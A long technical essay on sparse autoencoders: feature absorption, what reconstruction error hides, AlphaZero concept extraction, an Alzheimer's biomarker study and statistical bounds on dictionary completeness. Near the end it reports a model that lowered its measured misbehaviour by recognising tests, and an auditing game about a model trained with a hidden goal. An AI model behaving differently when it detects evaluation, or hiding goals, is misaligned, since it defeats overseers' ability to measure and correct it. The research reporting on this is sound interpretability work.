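When every feature was equally common, the same three types still explained about 67 percent of the variance, but one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, so differences in frequency can't explain the poor recovery. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The other types could apparently approximate the activations using many different sets of directions.

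In the realistic version, the four types of SAE had errors of about the same size, but one found around five times as many features as the others. The variance explained alone could not have shown which SAE that was. These SAEs left 29 to 33 percent of the variance unexplained, so the experiment doesn't show that features can go missing when the error is tiny.

The researchers then trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. One version fixed the dictionary at random directions, so training could adjust only when each latent was active and how strongly. With about 160 active latents, this version explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a normal SAE. A milder version, which let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher, explained 79 percent. On an automated interpretability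 test, the milder version scored 0.88 and the normal SAE 0.90.

That near-tie is less damning than it looks, because a direction can move a long way while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, and the rule allows it to turn until its cosine similarity to that feature is about 0.6. The milder version could therefore learn a good deal. The fully random dictionary is the stricter control, and variance explained clearly distinguished it from a trained one, but the probing test did not. With one popular type of SAE and about 225 active latents, the best single latent for a concept reached an accuracy of 0.70 whether the dictionary was random or trained. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

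### A silent latent in a perfect reconstruction

An SAE can misrepresent features even when its reconstruction error is zero. Take x = f − g again, with f = 1 and g = 0.4. The activation is 0.6, and an SAE with one latent for each sign reproduces it exactly, with the latent for f at 0.6 and the latent for g at 0. If both features equal 1, they cancel and neither latent is active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the first effect feature shrinking and the second feature vanishing. The model itself has merged the features, so no decomposition of this activation alone could separate them.

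Feature absorption is more troubling, because the activation contains both features intact. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain it with two features, "starts with S" and "is the word short". The second never occurs without the first. Call their directions s and t, and suppose they have length 1 and are at right angles. On "snake" the activation is s, and on "short" it is s + t. Two dictionaries reproduce both activations exactly:

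| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected solution | s | t | Latent 1 | Latents 1 and 2 |
| Absorption | s | s + t | Latent 1 | Latent 2 only |

The reconstruction error is zero either way, but absorption needs only one active latent on "short". It also lowers the older penalty on total strength. With directions scaled to length 1, the total strength on "short" is 2 in the expected solution and √2, or about 1.41, with absorption. Training therefore favours absorption. Latent 1 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short".

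Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training small SAEs on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed one feature, present on 5 percent of inputs, so that it occurred only with another feature, present on 25 percent. The latent for the more common feature stopped activating when both were present, so it missed a fifth of that feature's occurrences.

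The same pattern appeared in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was not active on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activation. Instead, a latent that responds to forms of "short" was active. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's direction for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active, so it supplied about as much of that direction. Setting this latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from it.

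The information about the first letter is still in the latents, and a probe that combines both will find it. But a person who reads one latent at a time can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose someone studying a medical model finds a latent that activates on infections that respond to antibiotics, but not on one such disease. They might think the model has discovered an exception, when the SAE has only moved the general feature into the latent for that disease. This can happen even when the reconstruction error is zero, so checking the error won't reveal it.

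Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, though they looked only at first-letter features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Widening a dictionary can therefore reduce the reconstruction error while making the latents for general concepts less reliable.

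## Whether a model's newest knowledge lies in the unexplained part

An SAE's training objective doesn't depend on what people already know, so an SAE can miss a familiar feature as easily as an unfamiliar one. If a model's new knowledge does collect in the reconstruction error, it must be because new knowledge tends to have some other property that SAEs handle badly, such as being rare.

### What counts as new

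For someone who studies a network to learn about the world, knowledge is novel if it is true, the model uses it, and people don't already have it.

An unfamiliar pattern in a network has to be true to count as knowledge, because networks also learn unfamiliar mistakes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen. Without looking ahead, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overrates the defensive importance of a pawn on g2. Someone who found this pattern without knowing the best move might mistake it for a chess insight.

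The model also has to use the knowledge, because a probe can find properties in an activation that have no effect on the output. "Unknown to people" is stricter than "unknown" in *Position*, where a concept is unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to a question. For example, a researcher might learn from an SAE that surprise predicts which headlines people click on, but surprise is a familiar idea.

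New knowledge doesn't have to be rare or hard to describe. Before Kepler, nobody knew that planets move in ellipses, although the fact can be stated in one sentence and the observations had reflected it all along. A network trained to predict planetary positions would have needed some version of the ellipse for every prediction. Knowledge can also be rare or hard to describe without being new. The location of a San Francisco coffee shop is rare in text, but it is easy to describe and plenty of people know it. Most people can recognise a friend's voice but can't describe it.

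### The argument for concentration

The case for expecting new knowledge in the error rests on three premises:

1. People don't write down what they don't know, so a model's new knowledge is relevant to few tokens in the training data.
2. SAE dictionaries favour features that are common in their training data.
3. A concept unfamiliar to people may have no short sparse form, meaning that no small set of dictionary directions adds up to it.

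If new knowledge is rare and dictionaries mostly represent common concepts, they will tend to lack latents for new knowledge. A concept that can't be expressed with a few latents would exceed the SAE's limit on active latents, so part of it would end up in the error even if the concept is common.

### Unwritten patterns can be common

Nobody has written down an unknown law, but data can still follow it. For example, protein sequences follow rules that biologists have not described, and a model trained on proteins might need one of these rules for millions of sequences.

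New knowledge is more plausibly rare when a model forms it by connecting scattered facts. Suppose some papers link a drug to a protein, others link the protein to a disease, and no paper mentions the drug and the disease together. A language model that has connected the drug to the disease contains new knowledge, but that knowledge helps it predict almost none of the tokens in its training data. Still, the drug, the protein and the disease could each have a latent.

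The frequency of a concept that matters most for an SAE is its frequency in the SAE's own training data. Lin and colleagues trained transcoders for Leela on 12.5 million positions (800 million tokens, with one token for each of the 64 squares) from games people played on the website Lichess. If Leela has a plan for positions that people rarely reach, the plan will be rare in this data even if it comes up constantly when Leela plays itself. The researchers' choice of data can therefore make new knowledge rare.

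### Common is not the same as known

There is good evidence that dictionaries capture common features better than rare ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept's frequency largely determined whether it had its own latent, and in artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, most SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that reconstruction error is lower for more common token sequences. But this bias makes new knowledge harder to capture only where that knowledge is rare.

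Researchers could also train SAEs directly to favour known concepts. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* describes a training penalty that can protect chosen properties, so that a linear probe can still read them from the reconstruction. In a test on artificial data where the protected features were weaker than the others, the penalty reduced the distortion in what probes could read about them by 25.3 percent, with no observed increase in reconstruction error. Researchers can protect a weak concept this way if they can specify it or a family it belongs to, which is harder for a concept nobody has thought of. As such methods spread, the error could hold a larger share of the concepts nobody thought to protect.

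### Short in words and short in directions

A model can represent a concept with a single direction even if the concept takes pages to explain. SAEs learn directions from activations rather than human vocabulary, so a concept's unfamiliarity to people does not in itself keep an SAE from finding it. SAEs do have trouble with concepts that a model spreads thinly over many directions, because they limit how many latents can be active at once. But nobody has shown that models spread unfamiliar concepts more thinly than familiar ones.

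A model's new knowledge can also be a combination of familiar ideas. If the model applies two such ideas together where no person would, the SAE may reconstruct the activation well with a latent for each. The new knowledge is then in the joint activity of the two latents, or in the connection that makes the model combine them, and not in the error. But the separate latents don't always stay active when the ideas are combined. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared prompts containing a noun with prompts that added an adjective, and found that some latents that were active for the noun alone became inactive.

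### How often a useful concept comes up

A general concept is useful because it applies to many cases, which also makes it common, at least within its field. Suppose a new medical concept helps predict one in a thousand tokens of clinical text. By the rule from Sonnet, a clinical dictionary needs only a thousand live latents to have a roughly even chance of including it. If clinical text makes up a thousandth of a general dataset, a general dictionary would need about a million live latents for the same chance, far fewer than Sonnet's largest dictionary had. The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues are consistent with this, since training on medical text mainly reduced the linear error, where unlearned features are most likely to be.

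A fact about a single enzyme would be much harder to find, whether it was new or old. The missing features that Olah described in his note for Anthropic, such as coffee shops and street intersections, represent things that people already know. They show that dictionaries lack specific knowledge, but give no reason to think that the missing knowledge is new.

Even if a dictionary lacks most of a model's new knowledge, the missing features may be a poor place to look for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dictionary contains 10 million features, of which 100 are new to people, and lacks another billion, of which 1,000 are new. It then lacks 91 percent of the new features, but also 99 percent of the familiar ones. One feature in 100,000 is new inside the dictionary, compared with one in a million outside it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but showing that a lot of new knowledge is missing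 from a dictionary isn't enough to show that it is concentrated among the missing features.

### Latents that nobody can name

A new concept can have its own latent and still go unnoticed, because dictionaries are too large for people to read. *DECODE* (2026) puts the usual size at 16,384 to 262,144 latents, each with dozens of examples. Researchers therefore leave most of the labelling to language models, and score each description by how well it predicts the latent's activity. If nobody has a word for the concept, the description will probably be vague or wrong, and the latent will score badly. A researcher who keeps only high-scoring latents will discard it.

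*DECODE* points out that a low score can also result from a problem with the SAE, the metric or the model that writes the explanation, and that no correct explanations exist to check against. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that the latents that stopped activating when an adjective was added may be somewhat harder to explain automatically, but warns that this doesn't make them less relevant to the model.

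Protein models provide the best evidence of unnamed latents. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learned from protein sequences. They compared about 10,000 latents per layer with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of known protein properties. Fewer than 20 percent of the latents matched a concept. When they shuffled the model's weights, no latents matched, so the matches reflect what the model had learned.

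The other 80 percent include known biology that the comparison missed, and they may also include undiscovered biology. Simon and Zou identified one unlabelled cluster as responding to glycosyltransferases, a familiar family of enzymes. The scoring method also affects which latents appear to match known biology. One latent responds to just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of positions long. It was active in all 45 of the domains tested and nowhere else, but it covered only 1.1 percent of their positions. If recall is counted by position, its F1 is about 0.02, which would look like a failure. Simon and Zou counted recall by domain instead, which raises its F1 to 1.

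Language models have the opposite weakness, because they will describe anything. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 latents of another protein SAE. Eleven standard categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, account for 16,113 of them. A latent for something new would probably have received a familiar description too. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that such labels can carry over the labelling model's biases and limits. It instead matched an image generator's latents with labelled regions of pictures and assigned a label only where the overlap was large enough, so a latent for something outside the list of labels stays unlabelled.

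People can sometimes recognise a pattern before they can name it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) counts a latent as interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, without a written explanation. A latent that does well on this test but badly on tests that use written explanations would be a good candidate for a new concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for machine concepts. Their demonstrations used new words to control the length and variety of a model's responses. People already had these concepts, so the demonstrations didn't test the harder task of teaching people a machine's concept.

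Unlike a missing feature, an unnamed latent is already part of the reconstruction, so a more accurate SAE would not help anyone notice it.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The best-documented attempt to extract new concepts from a network is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023). Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, without using an SAE, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

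AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. The earlier study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector v that solves this problem:

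make |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … as small as possible, with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the network's activation along the preferred line, and z⁻ is its activation at the same step of a worse line. The dot product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Suppose one entry of the activation is always higher along the preferred line than along the worse one, while the other entries are sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Then a vector with a positive value in that entry and zeros elsewhere meets every condition. As written, the conditions also allow a vector of all zeros, so a practical search must require some positive difference. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

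Schut and colleagues tested whether each vector could be used for teaching, which filtered out 97.6 percent of the concepts. For each vector, they found other positions that satisfied its conditions and used them as lessons for an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version had to disagree with the final one on more than 80 percent of the concept's positions. They then checked whether the earlier version did better on positions it had not seen, and compared the result with that of lessons from random positions.

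### Scoring novelty

To estimate whether a concept was new to people, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. For each set, they calculated a list of perpendicular directions that describe how the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions on each list:

novelty = (squared error with k human directions) − (squared error with k AlphaZero directions)

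For example, let a concept vector be (1, 2, 2), with a squared length of 9. Suppose the human list starts with the first axis and then the second, while AlphaZero's starts with the second and then the third. The human and AlphaZero errors are 8 and 5 with one direction each, and 4 and 1 with two, so the novelty is 3 in both cases. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1 percent. Of every thousand original vectors, about 17 would pass both filters.

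The analysis concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than human games did. In one of these layers, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while human games spanned 7,857.

The score measures whether a concept fits the positions that arise in human games. It is only indirect evidence of what humans know, because grandmasters may understand ideas they seldom get to play. Any positive difference also counts, however small.

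### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

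| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry may be a misprint, since the published gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was surprising here. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

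The evidence that the grandmasters learned specific concepts is modest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts is at least 0.32, which puts the average at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although it included that control for the student network. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general.

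### What it implies for decompositions

Schut and colleagues represented each of these concepts as a single vector and could use it to find more positions for teaching the same idea. If the concepts are new, then at least some new concepts have a simple form. The method could find only concepts with such a form, so the results don't show how common they are.

The concepts were easier to represent than to name. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture them fully, and that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas. They linked one new concept to labelled ones such as "space" and "recapture", but a chess player would learn very little from those labels. They avoided the problem by teaching the concepts with examples. Even with a perfect SAE latent for the concept, they would have needed a similar way to convey it without a name.

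The study can't show whether an SAE would have found these concepts or left them in its error. The novelty filter selects vectors that directions from human games reproduce worse than directions from AlphaZero's games, so an SAE trained only on human games might also reconstruct them worse. There is some evidence that dictionaries can learn such plans. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach to Leela, using a dictionary designed to pick out differences between activations, and reports new strategic concepts.

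### An experiment that would decide it

No published study appears to have compared how well an SAE's output and its error preserve known and novel knowledge. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) includes a test with a "novel concept" and unseen data points, but its concepts include everyday categories such as a kind of fish.

Chess would be a good place to try it. Researchers could find concept vectors in Leela with Schut and colleagues' method, train an SAE on the same layer, and split its error as Engels and colleagues did. This divides each activation x into three parts. Apart from constants, which cancel when we compare two lines of play,

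v · x = v · SAE(x) + v · (linear error) + v · (nonlinear error)

Suppose a concept's score is 2.0 higher along the preferred line than along a worse one. If the reconstruction contributes 1.2 of that difference and the two parts of the error contribute 0.5 and 0.3, the reconstruction accounts for 60 percent and the error for 40 percent. The researchers would calculate the same shares for familiar concepts, such as control of space, using vectors found in the same way.

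The comparison needs pairs of known and novel concepts that are equally common in the SAE's training data and equally strong when present. Without this matching, the experiment would only confirm that SAEs miss rare or weak features. It would be worth running both with and without matching. If novel concepts lose more in reconstruction only without matching, rarity or weakness explains the difference. If they still lose more with matching, something about unfamiliar concepts makes them harder to reconstruct, as the premise about short sparse forms predicts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends testing possible causes of failure one at a time, which here would mean varying the dictionary size, the number of active latents, the training data and the encoder separately.

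Researchers could run a test closer to scientific discovery on proteins. They could take a protein model and an SAE, both trained before a certain date, and compare properties that biologists had described by then with those described later. They would need to train probes for these properties, and ordinary linear probes could mislead them. The linear error is a matrix times the activation, so if the matrix is invertible, a probe could recover every linearly readable property from the linear error, even one that is almost absent from it. Penalizing large probe weights, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* does, reduces this problem. With a penalty of 0.01, a probe recovers about 99 percent of a signal with a variance of 1, but only about 1 percent of the same signal shrunk to a hundredth of its amplitude.

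Biologists may also have described some properties later because those are rarer or harder to put into words, so the two groups would again have to match in frequency and strength. Even then, a later description doesn't guarantee that the model used the property, so the researchers would have to remove that property from the activations and check that the model's predictions change.

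## How complete an extraction has to be

A decomposition could lose much of a model's new knowledge and still be useful, depending on what someone wants to learn from the model. Someone who wants one new fact can take a hint from a single latent and test it outside the model. Someone who wants a method, such as a way to diagnose a disease from a blood sample, needs every step that affects the result. Someone who wants to claim that the model contains no other knowledge about the disease, or uses no other knowledge in its diagnoses, needs a decomposition that leaves out almost nothing.

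### A hint that people can check

*Position* sorts the published results on SAEs by where the concept comes from. In most of the tests where SAEs did badly, the researcher named a concept in advance and then tried to detect it in text, make the model express it, or remove it from the model. In the tests where SAEs did well, researchers used them to find concepts. In one, they trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe those latents. Each description was a hypothesis about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

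The paper's main reason for optimism is that people can check such a hypothesis without the SAE. Once they have a description of the concept, they can label the headlines directly and see whether the labels predict engagement. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests would be a poor protest detector, but it is good enough to suggest the idea, and the labelled data will include the headlines it missed.

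The check has to use data that wasn't used to choose the latent. If a researcher tests 10,000 latents that are unrelated to some outcome, about 500 will pass at the 5 percent level by chance. A more complete dictionary doesn't help with this, and could make it worse by adding latents to compare.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that Prima Mente trained on DNA sequences and methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that helps regulate genes. Some of the training data was cell-free DNA, fragments that circulate in blood. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it.

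Goodfire wanted to know what this classifier relied on. Linear probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades accurately encodes both the methylation and the length of a fragment, but they couldn't show which of the two mattered for the diagnosis. So Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had applied it systematically to Alzheimer's.

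To test the idea without using the model, they calculated seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They then repeated feature selection on 100 resampled versions of the training data, and 11 of the 2,478 candidates were selected at least 90 times. A simple classifier using these 11 measurements had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. Similar classifiers using methylation or estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. A classifier combining all three kinds of measurement reached 0.84 on the same people but only 0.51 on a Parkinson's disease dataset, so the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's.

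With so few people, the result is only a promising lead. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, overlap too much to establish that fragment length is the better predictor. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected instead of the disease. The separate study makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

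These test scores don't depend on how complete the SAE was, because the 11 measurements come straight from the DNA. But the claim that fragment length dominates the model's own decisions does depend on it, because a ranking of latents would have missed any methylation signal in the SAE's error. It's a real possibility that some was there, since the probes had already shown that the model encodes methylation.

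The researchers had also thought of fragment length before they trained the SAE, since they had built a probe for it. The SAE helped them decide which known property to take seriously. This is useful, but it is easier than recognising a property nobody has described.

### Methods that people will carry out

A method can fail because one step is missing, even if every other step is right. In the AlphaZero puzzle, a player who learned about the queen sacrifice but not the bishop move that provokes the pawn to h6 would end up in a lost position. If researchers have a 95 percent chance of recovering each step of a ten-step method, independently of the others, they recover the whole method only about 60 percent of the time. The same compounding makes long paths in circuit graphs vulnerable to error nodes.

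How complete an extraction has to be also depends on who will use the method. A doctor who always checks kidney function before prescribing certain drugs doesn't need to extract that step from a model. But people can't supply the new step themselves, and that is the one they are trying to extract.

People will usually notice if an extracted method is missing a step that every case needs, because the method will fail when they try it. A missing exception is harder to notice. Suppose a model has learned that a treatment harms one patient in 2,000 and can tell which patients are at risk, but the extracted method omits this exception. If researchers try the method on 300 random patients, there is an 86 percent chance that none of them is at risk. They would need about 6,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of including at least one who is.

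An easier test is to run the method and the model on a very large number of recorded cases and compare their outputs. Researchers would have to examine each disagreement individually, because a high rate of agreement can hide a systematic gap. The circuits for GPT-2's names task matched almost all of the model's correct answers but fewer than half of its mistakes.

But people don't always need the model's own method. They can use and test the 11-measurement classifier for Alzheimer's whether or not Pleiades does anything similar. If they only want something that works, they can judge the classifier by its results and accept that the model's method may be better.

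### Claims that nothing else is there

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify a property such as "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope assumes there is one correct list. People who use a network as a microscope would want a similar assurance if they claimed to have extracted all the information it contains about a drug.

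A single missing feature can make such a claim false, so a dictionary that contains 99 percent of the relevant features isn't enough. A low reconstruction error isn't enough either, because a small component can have a large effect. In Anthropic's experiments with lens directions, a component that accounted for about 6 percent of a concept's variance produced most of the effect on the answer.

A narrower claim is easier to test. To support the claim that the Alzheimer's classifier uses only fragment length, researchers could remove all length information from the activations and see whether performance falls to chance. They could also keep only that information and see whether performance persists. Both tests work on the whole activation, including the part that an SAE leaves unexplained. But they show only what the classifier uses on the samples tested, and Pleiades could still contain information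 about Alzheimer's that none of those samples elicits.

### What random checks can rule out

Nobody can inspect millions of latents individually, so researchers check a sample. Suppose a fraction p of the items are faulty. The chance that n independent random checks find no faulty item is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if n checks find no faults, we can be 95 percent confident that

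failure rate < 3 ÷ n

Three hundred checks that find no faults put the failure rate below about 1 percent, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1 percent. If n checks find one fault, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n. It also rises if the person or model doing the checking makes mistakes. A checker who recognises only half of the faults needs twice as many checks to reach the same bound, so the bound after n checks that find no faults is 6 ÷ n.

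The bound applies only to items that could have been drawn. Suppose a researcher draws 300 latents at random from a dictionary of 10 million and finds that all their descriptions are right. Under the bound, up to 100,000 descriptions in the dictionary could still be wrong. The result gives no information about features without a latent, because the researcher could not have drawn them, and that would still be true after checking three million latents without finding an error.

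Drawing tokens is better, since a token can involve a feature that the dictionary lacks. If the reconstruction leaves the model's top prediction unchanged on 10,000 random tokens, it probably changes the prediction on fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000. But the dictionary could still lack a feature that occurs once in a hundred million tokens. A sample would need about 300 million tokens to have a 95 percent chance of including that feature at least once, and somebody would still have to notice it. The tokens must also come from the kind of text that the claim is about, because checks on news articles don't bound the failure rate on chemistry papers.

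### Two dictionaries as two catches

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake, since they can't sample the fish they never catch. One solution is to catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. If they mark 100 fish, and 30 of the next 100 have a mark, they conclude that the first catch was about 30 percent of the population. The lake then holds about 333 fish. In general,

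N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both.

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting points can serve as the two catches. Paulo and Belrose trained such SAEs on the same text in the same order, then paired up their latents with an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity between partners. They ran the algorithm once on the directions that the encoders detect and once on the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30 percent of latents were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent between SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M.

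Putting the Llama figures into the formula gives about 437,000 features, or 3.3 times the size of one dictionary. The Pythia figures give 78,000, or 2.4 times. These estimates do not come from Paulo and Belrose, and they are too rough to quote as counts of the features in either model. The formula wrongly assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found and that everything a dictionary finds is a real feature.

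Rare features make the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 100 common features that every SAE finds and 900 rare ones that each SAE finds with a probability of 10 percent. Each SAE then has about 190 latents, and two SAEs share about 109. The formula gives 331 features instead of 1,000, because most of the overlap comes from the common features. Training both SAEs on the same text lowers the estimate further, since neither can learn a feature that never occurs in that text.

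Training artefacts make the estimate too high. Suppose instead that the model has only 100 features, and that every SAE finds them all but also has 100 latents that are accidents of its own training. Two dictionaries of 200 latents then share 100, and the formula gives 400 features, four times too many. The overlap also falls, and the estimate rises, when one SAE has a single latent for San Francisco and another divides the city between two more specific latents. The strict rule for counting a latent as shared has the same effect.

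The formula fits a further experiment badly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 percent of each one's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had a 42 percent chance of appearing in each run, only about 1 percent would have gone unmatched (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The latents that occur in just one run also add up to about 3.2 dictionaries' worth (9 × 0.35), which already exceeds the estimated total of 2.4.

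A more realistic estimate divides the latents into two groups. Suppose 35 percent of each dictionary never recurs. The other 65 percent must then recur about 65 percent of the time to produce an overall overlap of 42 percent. If each run finds about 65 percent of a shared pool, and those features fill 65 percent of its dictionary, the pool is about the size of one dictionary. SAEs of this size therefore seem to find the same 33,000 or so features repeatedly. The total stays near 33,000 if the latents that never recur are accidents of training. If they are instead real features from a huge pool of rare ones, the total could be almost any larger number, and nine runs without a repeat can't give an upper limit.

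The evidence suggests a mixture. The latents that were active least often were the least likely to recur, as we would expect if they represented rare features. But many unmatched latents were active often, so rarity can't explain all of them. Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, though some were clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Delisle and Tan's "tiles" can explain very few of the unmatched latents, since they made up only about 1 percent of the latents in use.

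The overlap depends as much on the SAE as on the model. It increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries and more active latents. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared in GPT-2, which would put the estimate at only 1.1 dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features. They also learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so they can't be used as independent samples for this estimate.

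Two Llama SAE dictionaries together contain about 1.7 times as many distinct latents as one. A second SAE is therefore a fairly easy way to get more hints when looking for a single new fact, but the same result makes it harder to claim that nothing is missing.

### Planting something to find

Researchers can avoid the sampling problem by adding knowledge to a model themselves. Google DeepMind's team describes an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The same design could measure how much an extraction method misses. If one group trains a model on 300 invented facts and another group recovers all of them from its activations, the method probably misses less than 1 percent of such facts.

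Tests with planted facts may overestimate how much a method can recover. Facts that a model learns in a short burst of extra training may be stored more prominently than those it picked up from two scattered papers, which would make them easier to find. Researchers could vary how often each planted fact appears and how many steps the model needs to infer it. This would at least show where a method starts to fail, which neither the reconstruction error nor a sample of latents can do.

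### The laboratories lower their aims

Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering in December 2025, partly because it could not say how complete an SAE had to be. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. In retrospect, it thought a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and asked "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" It now recommends proxy tasks, concrete tests where success would show real progress towards the final goal.

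Their view of SAEs is close to that of *Position*. They consider SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but prefer to build a dataset when they already know what to look for. For instance, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 percent because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers needed to understand only this one thing about the model, and they already knew what it was. They subtracted a direction associated with it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

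The post doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with enough time and investment, and it doesn't recommend that everyone stop pursuing it. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has been more pessimistic. According to interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

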